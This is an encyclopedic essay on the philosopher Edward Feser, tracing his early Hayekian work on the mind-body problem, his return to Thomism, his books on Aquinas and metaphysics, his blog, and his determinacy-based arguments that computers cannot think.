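# Edward Feser: career, books and arguments about minds and machines

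## Education and early work on the mind-body problem, to 2006

Edward Feser (born 1968) is an American Catholic philosopher who teaches at Pasadena City College, a community college in California. He defends Thomism, the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) and his followers, which rests largely on Aristotle. He uses the methods of analytic philosophy, the closely argued style that prevails in English-speaking universities. His subjects include the existence of God, the nature of the soul and the metaphysics behind modern science, and he argues that computers cannot think. He writes books and a widely read blog for both lay readers and philosophers. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in a *Times Literary Supplement* passage reprinted by the Independent Institute, credited him with a "rare and enviable gift" for making philosophical argument compulsive reading.

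Feser took a BA in philosophy and religious studies at California State University, Fullerton, in 1992, an MA in religion at the Claremont Graduate School in 1995 and a PhD in philosophy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1999. Pasadena City College lists him as Professor in its Division of Social Sciences. He has also been a visiting assistant professor at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, where he taught the philosophy of mind in 2003–04, and a visiting scholar at the Social Philosophy and Policy Center of Bowling Green State University in Ohio. Some of his early work was in political philosophy. His book *On Nozick* (2003) is about the libertarian Robert Nozick, and he edited *The Cambridge Companion to Hayek* (2006), on the economist and political thinker F. A. Hayek. Hayek also wrote a book about the mind, and Feser based his doctoral thesis on it.

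### The terms of the debate

Materialism is the view that everything real, including the mind, is physical. Dualists hold that the mind, or some part of it, is not physical. The version of dualism most people think of comes from René Descartes (1596–1650), who held that the mind is an immaterial substance that somehow interacts with a mechanical body.

*Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, a paper from Feser's Santa Barbara years, follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in treating qualia, intentionality and rationality as separate mind-body problems for materialists. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Intentionality is the capacity of thoughts and words to mean or refer to something, as a belief about Paris refers to Paris. Rationality is the capacity to move from one thought to another in line with the laws of logic. Most philosophers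 of the 1990s thought qualia were the hard problem. They expected to explain intentionality by causal links between brain and world, or by the flow of information, and to explain rationality by treating thought as a kind of computation. Feser thought intentionality and rationality were harder to explain than qualia. He has since changed his mind about nearly everything else in the field, but he still holds that thought is harder for materialists to explain than sensation.

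His later work also uses Aristotelian terms. Hylomorphism is Aristotle's view that a physical thing is a compound of matter and form, where the form makes it the kind of thing it is. A substance, such as a tree, has its own powers and ends, while an artifact, such as a watch, gets its function from its makers and users. The form of a living thing is called its soul, so an oak has a soul too. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Philosophical Anthropology*, the doctrine is that a living body without its soul is not an organism, and that only the rational soul has a claim to be immaterial. That claim rests on the intellect, which in Feser's usage is the power to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

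### Russell, Hayek and the thesis of 1999

Feser's thesis, *Russell, Hayek, and the Mind-Body Problem* (1999), starts from the failure of both materialists and dualists to explain how qualia relate to the brain. Feser suspects that both sides share a mistaken picture of what mind and matter are, and he draws on some neglected writings of Bertrand Russell to correct it.

It begins with a theory of perception, indirect realism, which holds that a physical world exists outside the mind but nobody perceives it directly. A person is directly aware only of experiences that the world causes, much as someone watching television sees images and infers the events behind them. One argument for this view, which Feser (2005) later presented to beginners in *Philosophy of Mind*, uses hallucination. A hallucinated dagger may look and feel exactly like a real one. If the two experiences are the same in character,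 the person is plausibly directly aware of the same sort of thing in both. That thing cannot be a dagger in the hallucination, so in both cases it is a representation in the mind.

Physics describes matter with equations that capture how events causally depend on one another, but not the intrinsic nature of the things involved. Feser calls this the structuralist thesis. Combined with indirect realism, it implies that the common conviction that brain tissue is utterly unlike a pain or a patch of red has no basis, because nobody knows what brain tissue is like apart from its causal relations. Qualia could then be features of the brain, and introspection our direct view of them. On this view, dualists are wrong to place the mind over and above the brain, and materialists are wrong to trust neurophysiology over introspection as a guide to what the brain is.

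Feser uses the Russellian view to answer the best-known arguments against identifying the mind with the brain. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about the brain but does not know what it is like to see red. On the Russellian view, Mary knows only the brain's causal structure, so she never knew everything about the brain. Other philosophers appeal to "zombies", creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness. Feser replies that anyone who conceives of a zombie is conceiving of a causal structure and leaving out whatever fills it. He gives the same answer to Saul Kripke's argument that a brain event could occur without pain, because that argument assumes we know enough about brain events to tell whether this is possible.

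On this theory, qualia are the inner nature of the matter in a brain. They may then be the inner nature of all other matter too, which would imply panpsychism, the view that mental properties exist everywhere in nature. Russell tried to avoid this conclusion by allowing sense data to exist with no one sensing them, as did Michael Lockwood, the Oxford philosopher whose *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* had introduced Feser to these ideas. Feser found this implausible and published a criticism of it. He turned instead to Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952).

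Hayek held that the brain is an apparatus for sorting stimuli and that a sensory quality is nothing but a position in the sorting system. Feser's example is the look of an orange. Seeing one triggers some of the neural impulses that an orange car also triggers, and others that a billiard ball does. These trigger further impulses associated with other kinds of fruit, and eventually a disposition to salivate and eat, but not to go for a drive. On this view, these connections make the experience a roundish, orangish one, and it has no further quality beyond them. Qualia are therefore relational. A rock has no comparable organization and so no qualia, which lets the view avoid panpsychism. But introspection then no longer reveals any intrinsic nature, and we know the inner world, like the outer one, only by its structure. Feser concludes that this dissolves the problem of qualia.

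The solution defends the identity of mind and brain against refutation better than it supports it. If nobody knows what matter is in itself, nobody can say that brain states are unlike qualia, but nobody can observe that they are alike either. Feser argues for the theory on grounds of economy, writing, in an echo of Russell, that it removes a mystery. He leaves the detailed case for each component to other philosophers. He also admits that Hayek never framed the problem in these terms, so the solution is "Hayekian" whether or not Hayek himself held it. The whole solution depends on indirect realism, and anyone who thinks that we perceive physical things as they are can raise the old objections again.

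The thesis also has a negative half, which has lasted better. Hayek argued that any apparatus of classification must be more complex than the things it classifies. To register a single orange, for example, a brain needs separate sets of connections for the color, the shape and each other property it perceives. A brain can make some of the rules by which it perceives and reasons explicit, but only by using higher-order rules that stay tacit. To make every rule explicit, it would have to be more complex than itself. Feser compares this with John Searle's argument that any rule a person consciously follows is open to several interpretations, as is any further rule used to interpret it. At some point the person must simply act, relying on capacities that are never spelled out. Feser concludes that intentionality and rationality are "ultimately inscrutable", though partial understanding remains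 possible. This falls well short of showing that thought is immaterial, because the argument limits what a mind can explain about itself, and on Hayek's own premise a sufficiently complex outside observer could explain more.

Feser later rejected the positive half of the view. As Feser (2012) recalls in *The road from atheism*, he described it in the thesis as functionalism in reverse. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whereas he held that introspection makes us directly aware of what causation is like from the inside. But if causation as such has an inside, then mind again seems to be present throughout the physical world. He then held that introspection gives us only representations of our inner life. A representation is already about something, however, so the revised account assumed intentionality and could not explain it. He eventually gave up indirect realism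 and with it most of the Hayekian position, although he returned to Hayek's philosophy of mind in the *Companion* and in a 2011 paper on Hayek and Karl Popper. He still believed that physics does not reveal the intrinsic nature of matter and that intentionality cannot be completely explained in naturalistic terms.

### The road from atheism

Feser wrote all of this as an atheist. He grew up Catholic and lost that faith at 13 or 14. He still believed in God for a few years, but had stopped by the end of his time at Fullerton. In the 2012 essay, he recounts from a decade later how he reversed himself. As an atheist, he held that if God existed there would be solid arguments for it, and that there were none. His master's thesis defended this demand for evidence against critics such as Alvin Plantinga. The problem of evil was never his main reason for disbelief. He also found it absurd to ascribe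 a humanlike personality and moral virtues to the cause of the universe. He still does, but he no longer believes that Aquinas and the older tradition ever ascribed them to it.

Feser's first doubts about materialism came from the philosophy of language. In "The Thought", the German logician Gottlob Frege argued that what a sentence expresses is something objective. Two people who grasp the Pythagorean theorem grasp the same thing, and it would be true even if neither of them had been born. Feser read this alongside related work by Alonzo Church, Popper and Jerrold Katz, and over several years he came to think that nobody could reduce the content of a sentence to the things a materialist would have to build it from: utterances, dispositions to behave, psychological states or social conventions.

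As an undergraduate, Feser assumed that mental activity was brain activity. Then he read Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, which persuaded him that the standard materialist theories were hopeless. Searle's naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, made his criticisms easier to accept, because they did not seem to commit Feser to anything religious. Searle's own theory, "biological naturalism", did not appeal to him. It looked to him like a form of property dualism, the view that a brain is one physical thing with irreducibly mental properties. For a while he leaned toward Colin McGinn's view that the mind has a natural explanation that humans may be unable to grasp.

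Feser came to Aristotle through ethics. He learned from Philippa Foot and from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* to take seriously the idea that what is good for us depends on our nature. MacIntyre also argued that modern moral concepts had become confused because philosophers had removed them from the older framework in which they made sense. Feser later made the same argument about the concepts of cause, substance, mind and matter.

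Feser came to Aquinas through teaching. As a graduate student in the late 1990s, he had to lecture on the arguments for God's existence, and at first he simply presented and refuted them. This bored him, and since the people who devised the arguments had not been stupid, he tried to defend them properly. William Rowe and Richard Taylor showed him that the cosmological argument, which reasons from the existence of the world to a cause of it, depends on the real question of whether the world is ultimately explicable. Reading further, he found that most of the usual objections to Aquinas's Five Ways failed because the critics had ignored the metaphysics behind them, especially the distinction between what a thing actually is and what it has the potential to become. His sympathetic interest gradually became agreement. He was arguing for God's existence in earnest in the summer of 2001, and he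 was a Catholic again by the end of that year. The essay leaves his reasons for returning to Catholicism in particular for another occasion.

By Feser's account, the only remaining case against Aquinas was that most philosophers did not take him seriously, and many of them had misread him. That is a fair reason to reopen the question, but neither it nor the work on Frege and Searle can settle it, since someone may reject every existing materialist theory and still doubt that the world has a divine cause. Frege did influence Feser's later thinking, though. John Cronquist, an atheist professor at Fullerton, had once told Feser's class that the mind-body problem was really the problem of universals, the dispute over whether general terms like "triangle" stand for anything beyond individual triangles. Feser puzzled over the remark for years. He now takes it to concern our grasp of abstract concepts,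 from which Aristotelians argue that the intellect is immaterial.

### *Philosophy of Mind*

Feser's introduction to the field appeared during this change of view. Catalogues give different dates for it because it came out twice. Goodreads' *The Philosophy of Mind* dates the first edition, subtitled *A Short Introduction*, to 25 July 2005. The publisher, Oneworld, reissued it with a new postscript as *Philosophy of Mind: A Beginner's Guide*, which Simon & Schuster's *Philosophy of Mind* dates to 27 October 2006.

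The eight chapters run from perception through dualism, materialism, qualia, consciousness, thought and intentionality to persons. In the preface, Feser promises the arguments on both sides and complains that other introductions lean toward materialism. He notes that materialism was a minority position among philosophers of mind until the 1960s, even among nonreligious admirers of science such as Russell and C. D. Broad. He concedes that this history cannot show that the minority was wrong, but it does give a beginner reason to learn the older arguments. The questions listed in the preface include whether computers can think.

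The book opens with Descartes and the question of how you know that you are not dreaming, a brain in a vat, or deceived by a demon. The first chapter then turns to indirect realism, which Feser later acknowledged had influenced the book. At the end of the book, in "Persons", he recommends Thomistic dualism, the view that the human soul is the form of the body but has one power, the intellect, that no bodily organ exercises. Because soul and body make up a single substance, the Thomist does not face Descartes's puzzle of how two separate substances interact. Descartes also treated all consciousness as immaterial. In Feser's mature statement of the Thomistic view, as Closer To Truth's *Feser's Neo-Thomistic, Neo-Aristotelian, Common-Sense Dualism* summarizes it, seeing, hearing and forming mental images are bodily activities that humans share with other animals, and only the grasp of concepts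 and what follows from it is not bodily. A mental image of a dog is always of some particular sort of dog, whereas the concept applies to every possible dog.

The book's opening and ending fit together badly. Indirect realism goes naturally with Descartes and Galileo's picture of matter, in which color and sound as we experience them exist only in the mind. Feser later blamed that picture for the problem of qualia. Closer To Truth reports him arguing that if color and warmth belong to physical things, there is no longer a gap between brain and experience to explain. In 1999 he had dissolved the same problem by saying that we know too little about matter to conclude that qualia have no place in it. The later solution depends on substantial claims about what matter is, so Feser has to defend Aristotle's account of nature as well as Aristotle's account of the mind.

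## The Thomist books and the blog, 2008 to 2019

Feser defended Aristotle's account of nature in five books between 2008 and 2019. In all of them, he argues that modern philosophers created their own problems about mind, morality and God when they stopped explaining nature in terms of Aristotle's forms and purposes.

### What the moderns gave up

Aristotle explained a thing by four causes: material (what it is made of), formal (its form), efficient (what brings it about) and final (what it is directed toward). Descartes, Hobbes and other founders of modern philosophy rejected formal and final causes and redefined the other two. They pictured nature as a machine with no ends of its own.

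A final cause need not be a conscious purpose. Feser (2009), in *Hitting the metaphysical snooze button*, gives the example of ice, which regularly cools the air or water around it. He argues that this regularity makes sense only if something in the nature of ice points toward cooling rather than some other result or none. Without that directedness, nothing in a cause would tie it to its effect, which would lead to David Hume's puzzles about why we should expect this effect from this cause and why we should expect the future to resemble the past.

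Feser also blames this mechanical picture for the mind-body problem. Descartes could put consciousness and meaning in an immaterial soul, but an atheist who accepts the same picture of matter has nowhere to put them. Natural law ethics holds that what is good for a thing depends on the ends its nature sets, so it loses its foundation if nature sets no ends. Aquinas's arguments for God also lose premises they need.

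Several of the writers Feser cites in support had no sympathy with Catholicism or Aristotle. W. T. Stace, an empiricist, wrote in 1948 that the loss of belief in natural purposes had undermined morality, and that philosophy rather than science had caused that loss. Alfred North Whitehead thought that the mechanical picture of nature left philosophers alternating between dualism, materialism and idealism. The literary historian Basil Willey observed that Galileo had ignored Aquinas without refuting him. Feser also sees a partial revival of Aristotle in recent philosophers of science, such as Brian Ellis and Nancy Cartwright.

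This history shows that physics could succeed without disproving purposes, but it does not show that purposes exist. It is also unclear whether the moderns created the puzzle about causation. Feser traces it to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, and *Aquinas beginners guide 1* (2010), a lay blogger's notes on one of Feser's books, finds Hume's argument in al-Ghazali in the eleventh century. Al-Ghazali also rejected Aristotle, so his case fits Feser's claim that the puzzle comes from rejecting Aristotle. But a follower of Hume can say that these critics uncovered a problem Aristotle had missed. Feser therefore needs direct arguments for forms and purposes, and he tries to supply them in much of what he wrote after 2008.

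### *The Last Superstition* and *Aquinas*

*The Last Superstition* (2008) replies to the New Atheists, above all Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett, Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens, who had written popular books against religion. Feser argues that their atheism depends on the mechanical picture of nature and that this picture is incoherent. Once we restore forms and purposes, he says, we can establish the existence of God, the immateriality of the intellect and a natural moral law. He traces the history of philosophy from the earliest Greeks through Aquinas to the moderns.

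Feser rejects the common view that Darwin abolished purposes. He argues that biologists still explain organs by their functions, and that no one can translate talk of functions into talk of efficient causes alone. He also finds purposes in lifeless nature. An atheist's hostile commentary, *The Last Superstition: The Final Insult*, quotes him as saying that the role of condensation in the water cycle is to bring about precipitation. This is harder to accept than the claim about organs, because a cloud that drifts off without raining has not failed in the way that a heart that stops pumping has. *Aquinas beginners guide 1* suggests that function may be what separates living things from the rest of nature.

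Feser also complains that the New Atheists attack the wrong arguments. In an interview with Charles J. Styles, *The best books on Arguments for the Existence of God*, he says that they focus on William Paley, who inferred a designer from the complexity of organisms. Paley thought of God as a person like us without our limits, a view that the philosopher Brian Davies calls theistic personalism. Feser defends what Davies calls classical theism, which starts from the idea that God explains why anything exists at all, now as much as at the beginning of the universe.

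Anthony Kenny reviewed *The Last Superstition* in the *Times Literary Supplement* in July 2011, and Feser (2011) reprinted extracts in *Kenny on TLS in TLS*. In them, Kenny agrees with the publisher that no one had made a stronger case against the New Atheists. He accepts Feser's revised history of philosophy and calls Feser's criticisms of atheist arguments decisive. But he finds Feser's versions of Aquinas's first two arguments for God "ultimately fallacious", and concludes that agnosticism is still the default position. He also accuses Feser of using the same tactics as his opponents: "tendentious paraphrase, imputation of bad faith, outright insult". He says he sometimes wished that the book had never mentioned Dawkins. In *Reading The Last Superstition* (2011), a self-described liberal writes that he would probably have thrown the book out during the first chapter if he had not already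 trusted Feser. He reports that Feser himself calls it an "angry book".

Feser referred Kenny's readers to *Aquinas* (2009), his introduction to the philosopher, where he answers Kenny's objections. He also addresses a common objection from physics. Aquinas held that whatever is in motion has something else moving it, whereas under Newton's law of inertia a moving body keeps moving unless a force acts on it. Feser denies that Newton refutes Aquinas. As Feser (2012) notes, he gave the question four pages in the book and later a whole paper, to which the philosopher Michael Rota wrote a response.

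### *Scholastic Metaphysics*

*Scholastic Metaphysics* (2014) defends in technical detail the ideas that the two earlier books rely on. The most basic is the distinction between actuality and potentiality. Parmenides had argued that change is impossible because something new would have to come from nothing. Aristotle replied that a thing has real potentials as well as actual features. A green banana is actually green and potentially yellow, and it ripens when something makes that potential actual. Matter and form are a case of the same distinction, because matter is what has the potential to take on form.

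Feser also distinguishes a thing's essence from its properties. In ordinary English any feature is a property, but Scholastics, the philosophers of the wider medieval tradition that includes Thomism, use the word only for features that follow from the essence without being part of it. In *Risible animals*, Feser (2015) applies the distinction to our capacity to find things funny, which follows from our being rational animals. Having four legs is likewise a property of cats. Injury can prevent a property from appearing, so a cat that loses a leg is still a cat. But if a whole class of things never shows the properties of a certain kind, Feser concludes that those things lack the essence of that kind.

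He applies this test to water. Hydrogen burns, but nobody can burn the hydrogen in water. He concludes that the hydrogen is in the water only "virtually", meaning that we can extract it, but while the water exists, water is the only substance present. This matters because a materialist may say that water, cats and people are nothing more than arrangements of particles. The philosopher Paul Symington raised a version of that objection in a favorable review, asking why we shouldn't grant potentials and ends to the particles and deny that anything larger is a substance. Feser (2014), in *Symington on Scholastic Metaphysics*, replied that something may sometimes block a property, as brain damage can block speech, but that the hydrogen in water never burns.

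A reader objected under the same post that soaked wood does not burn either, yet is still wood. The reader added that water holds only a fraction of the universe's hydrogen, so being trapped in water might be the unusual case. This is a good objection, because Feser's test works only if we can already say which conditions are normal for hydrogen. A critic who thinks the hydrogen is still present in water will say that being bound to oxygen is not one of them. Feser's other arguments, including that no one has reduced life, sensation or thought to anything lower, do not depend on the chemistry.

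Symington also suggested a possible defense of scientism, the view that science is the only source of knowledge. Science has had unrivaled success and has overturned many common-sense beliefs, so perhaps what it reveals is all there is. Feser answered that sight often corrects hearing, as when we see that the person who came in is not the one we thought we heard, but nobody concludes that hearing is worthless. In an essay for Public Discourse, he argues that scientism is either self-defeating or trivial. It is self-defeating because no experiment shows that science is the only source of knowledge. It becomes trivial if its defenders broaden "science" to include philosophical argument, because the term then also covers Aquinas's argument for an uncaused cause.

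The book has found readers outside philosophy departments. Feser (2026) reported in March that the British writer Mary Harrington had told a Washington audience that she "tore through it like it was an airport novel".

### *Five Proofs of the Existence of God*

Feser takes the five proofs in his 2017 book from Aristotle, Plotinus, Augustine, Aquinas and Leibniz. Each proof first argues for an ultimate cause or explanation and then argues that it has the attributes of God. The Aristotelian proof begins with change. McNabb and DeVito, in *Has Oppy Done Away with the Aristotelian Proof?*, reproduce its first stage in fourteen steps, which come down to these:

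1. Change is real, and it consists in a potential becoming actual.
2. A potential becomes actual only if something already actual makes it so.
3. Whenever a change occurs, there is some substance that changes.
4. At every moment of its existence, that substance needs something to actualize its potential to exist.
5. This actualizer either needs an actualizer of its own at that same moment or is purely actual, with no potentials at all.
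6. If it needs one, there is a series of actualizers, all acting at once, which either goes on forever or ends in something purely actual.
7. A series of this kind cannot go on forever.
8. So something purely actual exists.

Step 7 depends on a distinction between two kinds of causal series. In a linear series, the later members can keep working after the earlier ones disappear. The Big Bang led to the earth's orbit, but the orbit does not depend on it now. In a hierarchical series, the later members have their power only while they receive it from an earlier one. A desk holds up a cup because the floor holds up the desk and the earth holds up the floor. Feser allows that a linear series might have no beginning, but he argues that a hierarchical series needs a member whose power does not come from another, just as a paintbrush with an infinitely long handle would not move unless something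 could move it.

The second stage works out what follows from being purely actual. Change requires potential, so a purely actual being cannot change. If time measures change, the being is outside time. Matter is the potential to take on form, so the being is immaterial.

The atheist philosopher Graham Oppy replied that he has no reason to accept that a potential always needs something actual to actualize it (step 2), or that a substance needs something to keep it in existence (step 4). McNabb and DeVito defend Feser and complain that Oppy's earlier criticism of Aquinas overlooked hierarchical series. In *Oppy on Thomistic cosmological arguments*, Feser (2021) likewise says that Oppy does not engage adequately with the metaphysics behind the proofs.

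Joseph Schmid's *Stage One of the Aristotelian Proof* (2021) concentrates on step 4. Feser asks what keeps some water in existence right now, given that its matter could exist as separate hydrogen and oxygen. Schmid answers that the matter's potential to be water is actual, but it does not follow that anything is actualizing it at this moment. Perhaps the water exists now because it existed a moment ago and nothing has destroyed it. The cup needs the desk because gravity would otherwise pull it down, but on the International Space Station a cup stays where an astronaut leaves it. Schmid suggests that things need sustaining causes only when something is pushing them toward a different state, and says Feser has given no reason to think existing things tend toward nonexistence.

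Feser illustrates sustaining causes with coffee, which he says exists because of its water, the water because of its atoms, and the atoms because of their particles. But these are parts of the coffee, and Schmid points out that a series of parts would end in a smallest part, whereas Feser's God is not a part of anything. The example also fits poorly with *Scholastic Metaphysics*, which says that parts exist in a whole only virtually. Such parts are poor candidates for the actual things that keep the whole in existence.

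Schmid also objects to step 5, because something might need no cause of its existence and still have other potentials, such as a potential to move or to act. A reader of Feser's blog raised the same point in 2018, in the comments on Feser (2018), *10th anniversary open thread*. Other readers answered that anything with potentials is composite and therefore depends on something for its existence. But that answer relies on Aquinas's wider doctrine of composition, and Feser meant the proof from change to stand without most of his other commitments. A reader who already accepts *Scholastic Metaphysics* may find step 4 natural, but the proof as Feser presents it gives others little reason to accept that step.

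### *Aristotle's Revenge*

In *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), Feser argues that modern science presupposes Aristotle's metaphysics, though he considers Aristotle's physics outdated. He starts with the scientist, a conscious and embodied being who observes, reasons and changes his mind. Feser argues that we cannot understand such a being without the concepts of actuality and potentiality, form and matter, and efficient and final causes.

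He relies on what he calls retorsion arguments, which show that a person contradicts a claim by asserting it. For example, a physicist who concludes that change is an illusion has moved from doubt to belief, which is a change. Such an argument works well against someone who denies change altogether, but less well against a philosopher who accepts change and rejects Aristotle's analysis of it.

Feser then turns to the rest of nature. He holds that physics captures only the mathematical structure of the world, a view close to the structuralist thesis of his doctoral work. If physicists never mention potentials, that may be because their methods would leave them out even if they exist. Feser thinks we should expect to find potentials elsewhere in nature, since they exist in the scientist, who is part of the physical world. In later chapters he looks for them in space and time, quantum mechanics,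 chemistry and biology. He argues, for example, that evolution requires real species and real purposes.

The Aristotle scholar Monte Ransome Johnson, reviewing *Aristotle's Revenge* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, called Feser a "formidable polemicist" but doubted that the book had much to do with Aristotle. Its bibliography lists only one of Aristotle's works, and Feser hardly discusses what Aristotle wrote about scientific method or mechanics. Johnson also questioned Feser's use of physics. Feser says that relativity, on its most natural reading, describes a world with no potentiality, and that quantum mechanics describes one that is merely potential until measurement. Johnson asked what the concepts of actuality and potentiality add if neither theory uses the pair. He noted that many philosophers argue against reductionism without Aristotle, and concluded that the book would mostly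 serve readers who already share Feser's commitments.

In *Johnson on Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser (2020) conceded that he should have cited several works that Johnson listed. He said that he uses "Aristotelian" as other analytic philosophers do, for a family of ideas, and that the book is about whether those ideas are true. A reader noted in the comments that Feser had stated the same priority in the first chapter of *Aquinas*. Feser also objected that Johnson had given only one sentence to the longest chapter, which is well over 100 pages. Johnson had pointed out that Aristotle ranked indirect proofs below direct ones, and Feser answered that, as Aristotle himself says, nobody can directly prove something as basic as the law of non-contradiction. Feser has the stronger argument there, but he did not answer the point that other philosophers manage without Aristotle.

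Admirers could also misread the book. In his review, Jason Morgan praised Feser for showing that Aristotle "got science right", as far as the instruments of his time allowed, and Feser (2020) quoted the review with thanks in *Morgan on Aristotle's Revenge*. The Thomist John Brungardt (2019) also welcomed the book in *What Is the Philosophy of Nature?* and placed it in the older tradition of natural philosophy.

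### The blog

Feser started his own blog in September 2008, partly as an online supplement to *The Last Superstition*. He had previously written for two group blogs, Right Reason and The Conservative Philosopher. By the blog's tenth anniversary, he had written, co-written or edited eleven books, seven of them since it began. In a December 2015 post, *Christians, Muslims, and the reference of "God"*, he sided, with one qualification, with those who think that Christians and Muslims worship the same God. In the preceding months, he had posted on theories of humor, Augustine's view of language, papal fallibility and economic inequality, and had shared links about comic books and Steely Dan.

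Feser develops ideas across his blog and his books over many years. In 2015 he announced a talk at Harvard on the immortality of the soul, in 2018 he told readers that his next book would be on that subject, and in 2024 he published *Immortal Souls*. He also uses posts to test and extend what he has already published, as he did with the hydrogen in water.

He also argues with readers in the comments. In the blog's first month, a commenter wrote that dualism fails by Ockham's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Feser (2008), in *The Last Superstition*, replied that the razor applies only to probable explanations, whereas the main arguments for dualism are attempted proofs, like those in geometry, so a critic must find a false premise or a faulty inference. Nine years earlier, he had defended his own theory of qualia for its simplicity. The new standard is more ambitious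 but riskier, since a proof gives no partial support to someone who doubts one of its premises.

Feser also writes as a conservative and a traditionalist Catholic. History News Network's *Another Blog to Read* (2008) noted that he had already moved some way from libertarianism. He and the political scientist Joseph Bessette wrote *By Man Shall His Blood Be Shed* (2017), which defends capital punishment as legitimate in Catholic teaching. In *All One in Christ* (2022), Feser criticized both racism and critical race theory.

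Feser's tone varies with his opponent. Feser (2011) called the philosopher Alex Rosenberg's only argument for scientism "quite awful". In 2015 he answered the physicist Lawrence Krauss under the title "All Scientists Should Beg Lawrence Krauss to Shut the Hell Up Already". When the biologist Jerry Coyne defended Krauss, the atheist writer Jeffery Jay Lowder judged Feser's reply "simply devastating to Coyne". Feser had had a friendly exchange with another atheist, Keith Parsons, on Lowder's site. When the Christian apologist Greg Koukl accused atheists in general of suppressing what they know to be true, Feser answered that most people's natural knowledge of God is vague and that not all atheism is dishonest.

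He can be just as harsh with conservatives. After Glenn Ellmers reviewed *Aristotle's Revenge* for *Law & Liberty*, Feser suggested in *On Reviewing Imaginary Books* that Ellmers was not competent to discuss the book's contents. Ellmers protested in *The Cloud of "Tradition"* that he had called the book a "stupendous effort".

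## Arguments that computers cannot think, to Immortal Souls in 2024

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a machine running the right program would think. Searle had turned Feser against this and the other standard materialist theories of mind while Feser was still an atheist. Between 2011 and 2024, Feser published several arguments against computationalism. Their common theme is that the physical features of a symbol never determine what it means.

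### Popper's objection to causal theories

Feser (2011), in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, returned to the subject of his thesis, this time to argue against Hayek. Hayek had tried to explain intentionality by causal connections, as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor later did in other ways. On the simplest theory of this kind, a brain state means "cat" if cats typically cause it. Popper's objection, which dates from the 1950s, runs roughly as follows:

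1. On a causal theory, a word or brain state means whatever causes it.
2. Any such state has a long chain of causes. When someone sees a cat, the chain includes the cat, the light it reflects, the retina and the optic nerve.
3. Nothing in the causal facts marks out the cat, rather than the light or the retina, as the thing meant. Someone has to pick it out.
4. Picking it out is an act of interpretation, which already involves intentionality.
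5. So causal relations alone cannot explain intentionality.

Feser concludes that neither Hayek nor the later causal theorists have answered Popper. The later theorists would dispute this, since they add conditions meant to pick out the right cause without an interpreter.

In 2013 Feser added an example from the philosopher John Haldane. Every triangle is also a trilateral, a figure with three sides, so trilaterals cause whatever triangles cause, yet the two concepts differ. A causal theorist could reply that one concept contains the idea of an angle and the other the idea of a side, and that angles and sides have different effects. That reply may work for triangles, but Haldane's more general point is that there are indefinitely many ways of thinking about any one thing.

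### The determinacy argument

Feser's main argument comes from the philosopher James Ross. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, set aside animal perception and desire, which biology might explain, and asked about thoughts that can be true or false and have a logical form. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument at length in the *American Catholic Philosophical Quarterly*. Its basic structure is short:

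1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and drawing a valid inference. It is determinate if it has one exact form and no other. Ross believed that all thought has a determinate aspect, but mathematics and logic provide the clearest cases.

The second premise relies on an example from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Kripke defined a function called "quus":

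- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Suppose we have tested a calculator only on numbers below 57. Given 30 and 20, it shows 50, which is the right answer for both plus and quus. Now we enter 68 and 57, for which plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If the calculator shows 5, we will probably say that it has broken. But Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that an output is a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is supposed to be running, which is what we are trying to determine. An answer of 125 could equally be a malfunction in a machine for quadding. More tests will not help, because there will always be larger numbers we have not tried. We can ask the programmer, but then we are relying on something outside the machine.

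Several critics answered that we can tell what a calculator is computing by looking inside it. Tilly and Lola's *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013) criticizes Ross for treating the calculator as a black box. A former programmer made the same point in the comments on Feser's post, arguing that logic gates are not ambiguous, so we could tell whether a calculator found on an alien planet was adding or quadding. Another reader had already replied to an earlier comment of this kind with a question about voltages. A circuit whose output is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high is an OR gate if high voltage stands for 1, but an AND gate if high voltage stands for 0.

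Other readers noted that real computers do not perform addition exactly. A 32-bit register that holds 4,294,967,295 goes back to 0 when the machine adds 1. We call this an overflow, rather than the correct result of some other function, because we wanted the machine to add.

The critics are right that an engineer who examines the circuit can predict what it will do with 68 and 57, and the quus example alone gives no reason to doubt her prediction. But she will not learn from the circuit what its voltages stand for or which of its results are errors. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about meaning and correctness than about untested outputs.

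Peter Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, also appealed to logic gates, and Feser gave him two answers. The first was that whether a circuit is a working AND gate or a faulty version of something else depends on what its designer intended. The second was that a computer is an artifact, so its function comes from outside it. The second answer would also address a reader's objection that we can tell a sick cow from a healthy one by its physical features, because for an Aristotelian a cow is a substance and has its own standard of health.

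Dillard also suggested that Kripke had shown only a limit on our evidence, and that the physical facts might settle which function a machine computes even if we cannot tell. Feser replied that Kripke and Ross both meant something stronger. Kripke wrote that even an omniscient God could not find a fact that settled whether someone meant plus or quus. On his blog, Somewhat Abnormal (2013), the physicist Robert Oerter cited the philosopher Scott Soames, who had argued that Kripke uses "determine" in two senses. Oerter thought that Ross made a similar but more basic mistake. One set of facts can fix another even if nobody could deduce the second from the first. Quoting Kripke shows what he meant to prove, but it does not rule out this possibility.

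### Is thought itself determinate?

Kripke's skeptic argued that nothing in a person's behavior or experience settles whether that person means plus or quus. This threatens Ross's first premise as much as it supports his second. Feser replies that the skeptic has considered only words, sensations and mental images, which Thomists already regard as bodily and indeterminate. A mental image of a figure with 1,000 sides looks like one of a figure with 10,000 sides, or of a circle. But we understand how the three figures differ, so understanding them must be something other than having the images.

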